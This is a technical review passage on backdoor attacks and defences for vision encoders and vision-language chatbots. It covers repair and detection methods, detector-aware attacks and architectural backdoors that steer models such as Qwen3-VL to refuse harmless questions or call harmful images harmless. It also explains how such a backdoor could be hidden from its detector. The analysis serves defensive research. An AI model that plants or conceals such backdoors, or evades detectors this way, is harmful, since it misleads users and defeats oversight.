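In the main comparison, fine-tuning, CleanCLIP and PAR used 500,000 image-caption pairs from CC3M, InverTune used 50,000 ImageNet images, and GARD used 20,000. GARD's images are labelled examples of the same 1,000 classes used to measure clean accuracy, with captions of the form "a photo of a goldfish". Training with the clean-data loss alone raised the BadCLIP model's accuracy from 60.58% to 62.66%, so the data accounts for at least part of GARD's high clean accuracy.

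The team reran the other methods with GARD's 20,000 images. Fine-tuning, CleanCLIP and PAR then left an ASR above 77% for BadNets, BadCLIP and BadVision. InverTune's results hardly changed, at 4.19% for BadCLIP and 52.16% for BadVision. The team reported no clean accuracies for the rerun, which would have shown how much the data helps. If the rerun kept the usual ten epochs, it also cut training from about 78,000 steps, for 500,000 pairs in batches of 64, to about 3,100. The rerun shows that the older methods fail with 20,000 images, but not whether they lacked varied data or training time.

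Image-text retrieval gives a better idea of how much GARD reduces clean performance, because GARD used 20,000 CC3M pairs for it. GARD's clean score was lower than CleanCLIP's for all six attacks, by up to 5.7 percentage points, but its ASR was still at most 2.56%.

GARD needs most of its data to handle distributed triggers. With 1,000 images, it left an attack success rate of 14.62% for BadCLIP and 87.59% for BadVision. With 10,000 images, these rates fell to 2.10% and 15.91%.

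The repair images must also be clean. Wang and colleagues added triggered images with the attacker's label to the 20,000 and repeated the repair of BadCLIP. One such image raised the ASR remaining after repair from 0.82% to 19.03%, two raised it to 68.68%, and twenty raised it to 98.80%. This is probably because the clean-data loss now trains the backdoor into the model directly, while realignment uses the triggered image's false representation as its reference. Clean accuracy stayed between 60% and 61%, so the defender would not notice the problem. Checking 20,000 images by hand is feasible, but using a set taken from the web would be risky.

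### When InverTune picks the wrong target

InverTune's worst results in the large table are for BadVision. Wang and colleagues attribute them to the first step, which uses a local patch to identify the attack's target. For BadVision, this step identified the target as maraca instead of mushroom.

They also ran a controlled test in which BadCLIP used a distributed trigger and kept banana as its target. InverTune had correctly identified banana for the original patch, but it misidentified the distributed trigger's target as screen, and the ASR remained at 72.62%. When they supplied the correct target, the ASR fell to 3.45%. Since nothing else had changed, this is good evidence that the wrong target caused the failure. It also shows that InverTune's later steps can handle at least one distributed trigger.

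The paper's claim is too broad if it is taken to cover all distributed triggers. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, InverTune identified the correct target for Blended, SIG and WaNet, and in the large table it reduced Blended's success rate to 1.98% or less. The two failures involve distributed triggers that the attacker optimised for the encoder. Such triggers may well matter most, but the failures could be due to the optimisation as much as to the spatial form.

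### Attackers who know the repair method

Sun and colleagues tested two attacks designed to make InverTune's trigger reconstruction harder. The more effective one reduced the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 63.51%, but the repair still lowered the real trigger's ASR to 0.01%. Both attacks left the target easy to identify. BadVision was not designed against InverTune, but it undermined the defense far more by causing it to misidentify the target.

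GARD's developers also tested it against an attacker who knows the method and its settings. The first attack repeatedly applies two GARD updates to a copy of the model during training and rewards a backdoor that survives them. The second trains the encoder to react less to GARD's perturbations, which should leave the repair with little to correct. The team added each attack to BadCLIP and BadVision. The ASR was at least 97.01% before the repair and at most 0.76% after it.

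These tests are useful but fairly mild. A backdoor can survive two updates much more easily than the thousands in a full repair, and the attacker's calculation ignores how each update depends on the weights before it. A more natural way to evade GARD would be to use a trigger that neither probe can imitate. WaNet's warp may be such a trigger, because it can change some pixels by more than ε when it moves edges, and it isn't confined to a patch. GARD's experiments include neither WaNet nor BadCLIP++, whose backdoor survived several other repairs.

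Wang and colleagues tried ordinary adversarial training as a comparison, exposing the ResNet model only to global perturbations. BadNets and BadCLIP, both patch attacks, still had ASRs of 54.03% and 76.58% afterward, which suggests that this kind of mismatch matters.

### Cleaning the image at test time

ZIP and SampDetox try to destroy the trigger in each incoming image without altering the model. Both use a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into realistic pictures step by step. ZIP blurs the image or removes its colour, then uses the diffusion model to restore the lost content. SampDetox adds light noise to the whole image to counter faint triggers, then looks for visible triggers and adds heavier noise where it finds them. The diffusion model then removes the noise. Both methods suit a user who can reach the model only through an online service.

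Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, tested SampDetox and ZIP on LLaVA-1.5, a chatbot they had backdoored by fine-tuning its adapter, the small network that passes the image encoder's output to the language model. On questions about everyday photographs, SampDetox left an ASR of 94.53 to 99.61% across six attacks. ZIP reduced WaNet's ASR to 7.03%, probably because blurring disrupts its fine warp, but left the other five attacks at 74.22 to 95.31%. These figures come from the developers of a rival method, and both defences may do better on the classifiers they were designed for.

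### CleanSight: correcting attention

The rival method, CleanSight, changes the language model's attention. Zhang and colleagues noticed that in a chatbot with a backdoor, a triggered image draws an unusual amount of attention away from the question, which they call attention stealing. When they spread the attention evenly over the parts of the image, the attack stopped, even though the trigger's pixels were still in the image.

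For each attention head h in layers 10 to 12, CleanSight computes the ratio

r_h = (attention to the image) / (attention to the question)

as the chatbot generates its answer. These layers are where information from the image begins to mix with the text. The detector then compares the ratios with their means μ and standard deviations σ on 200 clean examples:

d = √( Σ ((r_h − μ_h) / σ_h)² ).

Suppose a head normally gives the image 0.10 of its attention and the question 0.40, so the ratio is 0.25, and the ratio's standard deviation is 0.10. If a trigger changes the weights to 0.30 and 0.20, the ratio rises to 1.5, which is 12.5 standard deviations above normal, and this head alone adds 12.5² to the sum. CleanSight flags an input if its d exceeds that of 99% of the clean examples. For flagged inputs, it finds the image tokens that receive more than a set amount of attention from any head and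 excludes them from attention in all later layers.

CleanSight reduced the ASR to between 0 and 4.74% for all six attacks on four datasets of questions and captions. It worked even on WaNet, which barely changes the attention maps of image classifiers, because CleanSight measures how the language model divides its attention between image and text rather than attention within the image encoder. The hardest attack was TrojVLM, which inserts the attacker's sentence into an otherwise normal answer. That answer still depends on the question, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that the shift in attention is smaller.

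Most of the published attack success rates are multiples of 1/256, so each test probably used 256 images. A measured rate of zero on 256 images is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%. Clean scores usually changed little, but for the VLOOD attack they fell from 66.54 to 53.26 on one dataset and rose from 53.65 to 64.97 on another. CleanSight should alter only the few clean inputs it flags by mistake, so neither change has an obvious explanation.

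CleanSight may remove more than the trigger, although the paper suggests otherwise. If LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens shared only a tenth of the attention evenly, each would receive 0.00017, which is above the default removal limit of 0.0001. CleanSight may therefore discard a large part of a flagged image. As a control, the team removed 90% of the tokens at random, and the BadNets attack still succeeded every time. A small patch covers only a few tokens, so random removal must often have deleted all of them. The trigger's information had probably spread to other tokens by then, and CleanSight succeeds because it removes those too.

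The appendix of *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* reports tests of CleanSight against attackers who know the method and add a penalty when they train the backdoor. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent before and after CleanSight.

| What the penalty rewards | BadNets | Blended | SSBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal attention ratios | 100 → 0 | 99.6 → 0 | 98.4 → 7.4 |
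| A normal score d | 88.4 → 0 | 98.8 → 0 | 52.7 → 4.2 |
| Even attention across the image | 89.4 → 0 | 97.6 → 0 | 100 → 0 |

The paper concludes that hiding the shift in attention would destroy the backdoor, which is a strong conclusion to draw from tests of three penalties. The detector still flagged at least 92% of triggered inputs, with a false positive rate of at most 8%, so the first two penalties clearly failed to make the attention look normal. The tests don't show whether stronger penalties would have succeeded.

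In the main experiments, half of the 3,000 fine-tuning examples were poisoned, far more than most attackers could manage. CleanSight also worked when 1% were poisoned, reducing the ASR of Blended from 87.5% to 2.7%. At 0.1%, no backdoor formed. On four versions of the newer Qwen3-VL, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, CleanSight reduced the ASR of three attacks from 100% to zero.

All these tests assume that the image encoder is clean. Zhang and colleagues reason that a user can compare a public encoder with the official copy and would notice any change. This check works only if the official copy is trustworthy. BadVision attacks the encoder and leaves the language model untouched, so the chatbot receives the features of a different picture and answers questions about that picture as usual. The chatbot's attention might then look normal, and CleanSight would have nothing to correct.

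## Model families and attack routes with little evidence

Most tests of detectors and repairs use CLIP, small encoders trained without labels, or chatbots built on CLIP-type encoders. There is much less evidence about how well these methods work on models such as DINOv2 or SAM3. Some attacks also leave the image encoder unchanged, so tools that inspect encoders cannot detect them.

### Coverage by model family

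The table draws on the lists of visual backdoor attacks and defences in Li and colleagues' survey, Abbasi and colleagues' attack taxonomy, and the studies in the preceding sections. It also includes three attack papers missing from Li and colleagues' lists: *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (2022), *BadSAM* (2023) and *BAPLe* (2024), which concerns medical models. The search was not exhaustive, so "none found" doesn't prove that no test exists.

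| Model family | Attack | Detector | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP and similar image-text encoders | Carlini and Terzis, BadEncoder, BadCLIP, BadVision | DECREE, DeDe, BackdoorIDS, BDetCLIP | CleanCLIP, PAR, InverTune, GARD |
| Contrastive encoders without text, such as SimCLR | BadEncoder, CTRL, Drupe | DECREE, DeDe, BackdoorIDS | *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* |
| DINO, DINOv2, DINOv3 | None found | None found | None found |
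| Masked image models | *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling*; an in-context attack (below) | None found | Fine-tuning, choice of example images |
| SAM | *BadSAM* | None found | None found |
| SAM2 and its variants | BadVSFM | STRIP, Spectral Signatures | Fine-tuning, pruning, PGBD |
| SAM3 | None found | None found | None found |
| Depth estimation | The same in-context attack | None found | Fine-tuning |
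| Medical models | BadVSFM on MedSAM2 and BioSAM2; *BAPLe* | None found | None found |
| Remote-sensing models | None found | None found | None found |
| Chatbots that read images | BadVision, TrojVLM and three attacks described below | BackdoorIDS, CleanSight | BYE, CleanSight |
| Robot models | ATAAT | Activation clustering | Circuit Breakers |

For visual encoders, Li and colleagues list only four defences: the patch-based detector by Doan and colleagues, CleanCLIP, DECREE and BDetCLIP. They describe research on defending models for specific visual tasks as limited. Abbasi and colleagues warn that defences for classifiers don't necessarily work for object detection or segmentation, where a model must also get positions, scales and individual pixels right. Five defences failed against BadVSFM, which is consistent with that warning.

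### Self-distilled, masked and specialised models

An empty row matters more for some attack routes than for others. The two-term objective for editing a finished encoder doesn't depend on how the encoder was trained, so nothing obvious protects DINOv2 or a masked autoencoder from this attack. A backdoored DINOv2 would also harm defenders, because *The Platonic Defense* uses DINOv2 as one of the references for judging other encoders.

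The training method matters more when the pretraining data is poisoned. DINO compares image crops, many of them small. If a patch trigger appears in one crop but not the other, training teaches the encoder to ignore it, whereas a distributed trigger survives in every crop. Patch poisoning may therefore work less well on DINO than distributed poisoning, but this prediction needs testing.

Masked autoencoders typically hide three-quarters of an image during training, so a trigger that fills one patch reaches the encoder only about a quarter of the time. Their loss compares reconstructed pixels with the originals and doesn't directly pull together the representations of images that share a trigger. The explanation for why the CTRL attack works depends on that pull, so it doesn't apply to masked autoencoders.

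BadVSFM reports the strongest medical result, an attack success rate of 88.6% on BioSAM2 with mask prompts. This result is for segmentation, so it provides little evidence about encoders that classify scans or match them with reports. Remote sensing has the weakest coverage. Satellite images often contain more than three colour bands, so the standard triggers and detectors would need adapting.

SAM3, unlike SAM2, accepts short text phrases as prompts, so an attacker could try to put the trigger in the phrase, the image or both. We can't infer how well any of these would work from the SAM2 results, because the ASR there depended strongly on the type of prompt.

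### Backdoors in in-context learning

Some vision models infer their task from an example. The user supplies an example image, its desired output and a new image, and the model fills in the output for the new image. If the example pairs a photograph with a depth map, the model returns a depth map of the new image. In *Context is the Key*, Abad, Picek and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in such a model, a large vision transformer that had learned seven tasks by filling in masked parts of images.

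The attacker controls training and wants the model to output a plain green picture whenever the new image carries a patch trigger. In one version, the researchers poisoned a single task and hoped to leave the others intact. In another, they poisoned two tasks in turn to make the backdoor spread. Every row of the table except the first shows results on triggered images. For segmentation, the score is the overlap with the true regions, where 1 is perfect. For removing rain and brightening dark images, it is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels, where higher is better.

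| Poisoned task and number of poisoned samples | Segmentation | Rain removal | Brightening | Relative depth error | Single-object segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, clean images | 0.49 | 27.01 | 22.26 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Segmentation, 5,000 | 0.05 | 20.54 | 14.95 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Rain removal, 3,250 | 0.48 | 11.90 | 18.19 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Brightening, 121 | 0.49 | 21.72 | 12.84 | 0.09 | 0.76 |
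| Segmentation, then rain removal | 0.31 | 10.13 | 11.42 | 1.17 | 0.00 |

Poisoning the segmentation task also ruined depth estimation and single-object segmentation, a task the model had never trained on. A backdoor planted through one task can therefore affect related tasks, even when the attacker doesn't want it to.

The apparent spread to rain removal and brightening is less certain. The trigger covers a tenth of the image, which lowers the PSNR even without a backdoor. For pixel values from 0 to 1,

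PSNR = −10 · log₁₀(mean squared error).

The trigger could lower PSNR even without a backdoor. A clean PSNR of 27.01 corresponds to a mean squared error of 0.002. If the error is 0.1 in the tenth of the image that the trigger covers and unchanged elsewhere, the average rises to about 0.012 and the PSNR falls to about 19, which is lower than the 21.72 that the model poisoned through brightening scored on rain removal. Testing the clean model on triggered images would show how much of each drop comes from the backdoor. The segmentation results don't have this problem, because two of the poisoned models still scored 0.48 or 0.49 with the trigger present.

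The paper's headline figure of 0.06% poisoned data refers to 121 brightening samples out of about 191,500 training samples. Those 121 were a quarter of all the brightening data, and the 5,000 segmentation samples were 2.6% of the total. Abad and colleagues found that lower rates had little effect, so this model needed far more poisoned data than CLIP does.

Fine-tuning on the complete clean segmentation data reduced the loss in segmentation performance only from 89.8% to 73.5%. It helped depth estimation much more, lowering the relative error from 0.43 to about 0.14. Choosing the best of 485 example pairs reduced the loss in brightening quality only from 67.3% to 65.9%. Abad and colleagues tested no detector. Any user would notice a green picture, so an attack that returned a plausible but wrong depth map would be more dangerous. These results don't show whether that is equally easy.

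### Targets chosen after training

In an ordinary backdoor, the attacker fixes the target or targets before training. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*, removed this limit in chatbots that describe images. They fine-tuned the chatbots on photographs with a small, unrelated picture pasted into one corner, using the small picture's caption as the correct answer. The chatbots learned a general rule to describe the small picture and ignore the rest.

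An attacker can then obtain a new caption by inserting a new picture. To make the insertion less obvious, the team replaced the picture with a faint pattern that produces similar features in a public image encoder. An attack counted as successful if the chatbot's caption scored at least 0.6 for text similarity to the target. The table gives success rates for LLaVA-1.6 with targets absent from the poisoned data.

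| Attack | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Small picture | 92.00 |
| Faint pattern | 86.00 |
| TrojVLM and MTAttack, with fixed targets | 0 |
| IAG, which generates triggers from text | 37.33 to 49.67 |
| Small picture, clean chatbot | 43.33 |
| Faint pattern, clean chatbot | 1.67 |

The clean chatbot also described the small picture in 43.33% of cases, because the picture was visible in the input. The faint pattern is therefore better evidence of a backdoor. The 92% for the small picture is about as high as the measure allows, because the chatbot matched the target in only 90% of cases when given the trigger picture alone.

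The team left the image encoder frozen, so the backdoor is in the language model. The faint pattern works like an adversarial example, making the unmodified encoder produce features of another picture, which the poisoned language model then describes. A detector or repair that deals only with the encoder would miss the cause.

Lin and colleagues tested Neural Attention Distillation, a repair method for image classifiers, on the image encoder, which the poisoning had not changed. The method lowered the attack success rate only from 92.00% to 89.33%, but this is weak evidence of how it would work on the poisoned part.

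A hidden-state detector trained on conventional backdoors with one, three or five fixed targets flagged at most 7.5% of 200 triggered samples from the new attack. A detector trained on the new attack might do better, so the result shows poor transfer between attacks and doesn't establish that the triggered samples have normal hidden states.

The paper gives arguments about Spectral Signatures and Neural Cleanse but no measurements. The argument about Neural Cleanse is convincing, because a defender can't search through every possible caption. The argument about Spectral Signatures is weaker because it assumes that varied captions keep the poisoned samples from forming a group. In the main setting, all of those samples have a picture pasted into the same corner, which might set them apart.

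### Changes in image style and wording

Attackers who poison a fine-tuning set rarely know what images and questions users will later submit. In *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift* (CVPR 2025), Liang, Liang and colleagues tested whether a backdoor still works when those inputs differ from the training data. They used an image generator to redraw training photographs in other styles, such as Expressionism, and language models to shorten or expand the questions and answers. They then used ten older attacks to plant backdoors in OpenFlamingo, a chatbot that reads images.

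With 10% of the data poisoned, all six image attacks had an ASR above 76% when the training and test images were similar, but most generalised poorly once the styles differed. The team concluded that a trigger generalises better if it doesn't depend on a particular kind of image or model and draws the model's prediction away from the ordinary content. Their attack, MABA, combines a fixed trigger in the image with one in the text and places both where the model's decision is most sensitive.

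MABA raised the average generalisation score from 0.318 for BadNets to 0.682. The abstract presents the difference as a 36.4% gain in "attack success rate of generalization", but the score is a ratio of success rates. The printed formula is

score = min[1 + (ASR_train − ASR_test) / max(ASR_train, ASR_test), 1],

where the subscripts stand for the attacker's data and the user's data. The sign must be wrong. An attack that drops from 90% to 45% would get 1 + 0.5, capped at 1, which is a perfect score. With the two rates in the numerator swapped, it gets 0.5, which matches the paper's description of lower scores as weaker generalisation.

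Even the corrected score doesn't measure an attack's absolute strength, since an attack that works 10% of the time on both kinds of data also scores 1. MABA's ASR of above 97% with only 0.2% of the data poisoned is a better indication of its strength. The experiments cover three chatbots, all attacked through the layers that connect images with text, so they don't show whether a backdoor in an image encoder survives the same changes of style.

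### Backdoors in the model's structure

The attacks described so far change a model's learned weights, whereas an architectural backdoor changes the program that defines how the model computes its output. Earlier research used such backdoors to change the labels that classifiers assign. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, July 2026) extended the idea to chatbots, image search and image generators.

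Their attacker publishes a model whose code contains two additions: a check for a trigger in the user's text, and a fixed vector s. Write h_l(x) for the activations at layer l. The altered model uses

h_l(x) + T(x) · s,

where T(x) is 1 if the text contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. Without the trigger, the added term vanishes and the model computes what it always did, so clean accuracy reveals nothing.

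The vector comes from two sets of examples, one that shows the behaviour the attacker wants and one that doesn't:

s = λ (μ_wanted − μ_ordinary),

where the μ terms are average activations and λ sets the strength. This is the same kind of difference that Karayalçin and colleagues used to find and remove backdoors in image classifiers. Here it serves to build one, with no poisoned data and no training. A few dozen examples were enough.

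Images affect the activations even when the trigger is in the text. Briglia and colleagues first computed the refusal vector from text alone, and it made LLaVA-1.5 refuse 64.8% of harmless questions about images. When they added the same black image to every example used to compute it, the rate rose to 98.7% at the same strength.

| Attacker's goal | Model | Success with trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|
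| Refuse harmless questions | Qwen3-VL | 100 |
| Refuse harmless questions | LLaVA-1.5 | 98.7 to 99.8 |
| Call harmful images harmless | Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-1.5 | 100 |
| Add violence to generated images | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 27.0 |
| Add violence to generated images | FLUX | 91.4 |
| Return a picture of a woman when the query concerns a man | BLIP | 65.1 |

The image-generation figures are for everyday captions from the COCO dataset. BLIP, an older image-text model, was used for search. Without the trigger, its top result showed a woman in 15.2% of cases. The manipulation also reduced the share of queries with the right picture as the top result from 34.8% to 11.7%, a drop that a user might notice even without noticing the bias.

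The tests on refusals and harmful images used the ordinary word "image" as the trigger. Anyone who typed that word would set off the backdoor, so a real attacker would need a rarer trigger. The image-generation tests used a lookalike character from another alphabet, which is more realistic.

#### Reading the code

Fourteen machine-learning practitioners reviewed a clean and a tampered version of the code for both Qwen3-VL and BLIP. The tampering made up 1 to 1.5% of each tampered file. For the first 15 minutes, the reviewers didn't know that anything might be wrong. Eight preferred the tampered Qwen3-VL file, ten preferred the tampered BLIP file, and nobody raised a security concern. After a warning and five more minutes, one reviewer found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL and nobody found the one in BLIP.

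The sample was small and the reviewers had little time, but they knew which files to read, and a real repository contains many more. Where an official version of the code exists, an automatic comparison would list every changed line. Loading the downloaded weights into a trusted copy of the code should also disable this backdoor, since the trigger check isn't in the weights. Neither remedy helps with a new architecture that has no official version. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't remove the backdoor either, because the check has no parameters to train.

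#### Reading the hidden states

The paper's detector looks for the jump that s causes. Activations usually change gradually from one layer to the next, so the cosine between neighbouring layers' activations stays within a normal range. The detector records these cosines for clean inputs and uses an isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers, to flag unusual sequences. It uses 12 values per input for BLIP and 108 for Qwen3-VL, where it computes three kinds of cosine for each of 36 steps between layers.

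Suppose a layer would otherwise leave the activations unchanged, and s is at a right angle to them. If s is r times as long as the activations, adding it gives a cosine of

1 / √(1 + r²).

For r = 0.5, the cosine falls from 1 to 0.894, which should stand out. If the attacker spreads the same shift over five layers, r is about 0.1 at each layer and the cosine falls only to about 0.995. Briglia and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could weaken the signal this way, but did not test such an attack.

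| Model | Triggered inputs flagged | False positive rate (%) | Trigger ranked as main cause (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 1,386 of 1,500 (92.4%) | 9.93 | 94.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 500 of 500 (100%) | 2.6 | 99.8 |

The team set BLIP's threshold to allow about 10% false positives, so that rate is not an experimental result. If one input in 10,000 carries the trigger, about one flag in 260 would be correct for Qwen3-VL and one in 1,080 for BLIP. But a defender who wants to know whether the model is compromised can look across many flags at which part of the input was most responsible for the score. A real backdoor would keep producing the same word, whereas false alarms should produce many different ones. The last column shows how often the method correctly identified the trigger as the part most responsible.

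In the Qwen3-VL test, the clean inputs did not contain the trigger word, so the detector might partly be reacting to the word itself rather than to the backdoor. Running the triggered questions through the untampered model would settle this, but the test did not include that comparison. Removing the word cleared 98.2% of the flags, which would happen under either explanation.

All these attacks put the trigger in the text and tamper with the language model or text encoder. An attacker could in principle add the same vector inside an image encoder, with a check for a visual pattern, and a defender could adapt the detector to it. These experiments included neither the image-encoder attack nor the adapted detector.

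#### Faults in memory

Attackers can also leave both the code and the published weights looking clean by flipping individual bits in the computer's memory, as Abbasi and colleagues describe in their survey. In one such attack, by Dong and colleagues (2023), the attacker releases a model that behaves normally until a single flipped bit activates the backdoor. A scan of the downloaded file would examine the model before the bit is flipped, so the defender would also have to check the weights while the model is running. The survey lists hardware attacks, the wider supply chain, defences with mathematical guarantees and benchmarks covering several tasks among the field's persistent gaps.

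### How many poisoned images an attacker needs

The closest image equivalent to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* is still the CLIP experiment by Carlini and Terzis. As their dataset grew to 3 million images, the backdoor kept its strength with 300 poisoned images but weakened with 75.

A simple model shows why both patterns could occur. With N poisoned pairs in a dataset of D pairs and batches of b, training takes about D / (b · N) steps from one poisoned batch to the next. If each clean step weakens the backdoor by a small fraction δ, the part that survives until the next poisoned batch is

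(1 − δ)^(D / (b · N)).

If the backdoor does not fade between poisoned batches (δ = 0), only the number of poisoned images matters. Suppose instead that it fades by 0.1% per step (δ = 0.1%), with a batch size b of 1,000 and N = 300 poisoned images. With 3 million pairs, there are 10 steps between poisoned batches, and 99% of the backdoor survives. With 400 million, there are about 1,333 steps, and only 26% survives. The attacker would then need more poisoned images for a larger dataset.

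The value of δ probably depends on the attack. Clean fine-tuning considerably weakened BadNets in CLIP but hardly affected BadCLIP++, so a near-constant number may be enough for some backdoors but not others.

For LAION-400M, an attacker would need 300 poisoned images if the required number is constant, and about 40,000 if the share must stay at 0.01%. Either number is easy for an attacker to supply, so the difference matters more to a defender who scans the data. At the 0.25% false positive rate that Huang and colleagues achieved on a much smaller dataset, a scan of LAION-400M would flag about a million clean images in either case.

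The newer studies don't settle the question. Abad and colleagues poisoned a quarter of each task's data, so the number of poisoned samples rose with dataset size. Liang and colleagues varied the share of poisoned data in their initial tests, but not dataset size. A direct test would keep the number of poisoned images fixed, train the same vision transformer on datasets of very different sizes, and measure both the ASR and how the embeddings cluster. At least one dataset would need hundreds of millions of images for the results to be informative about web-scale training.
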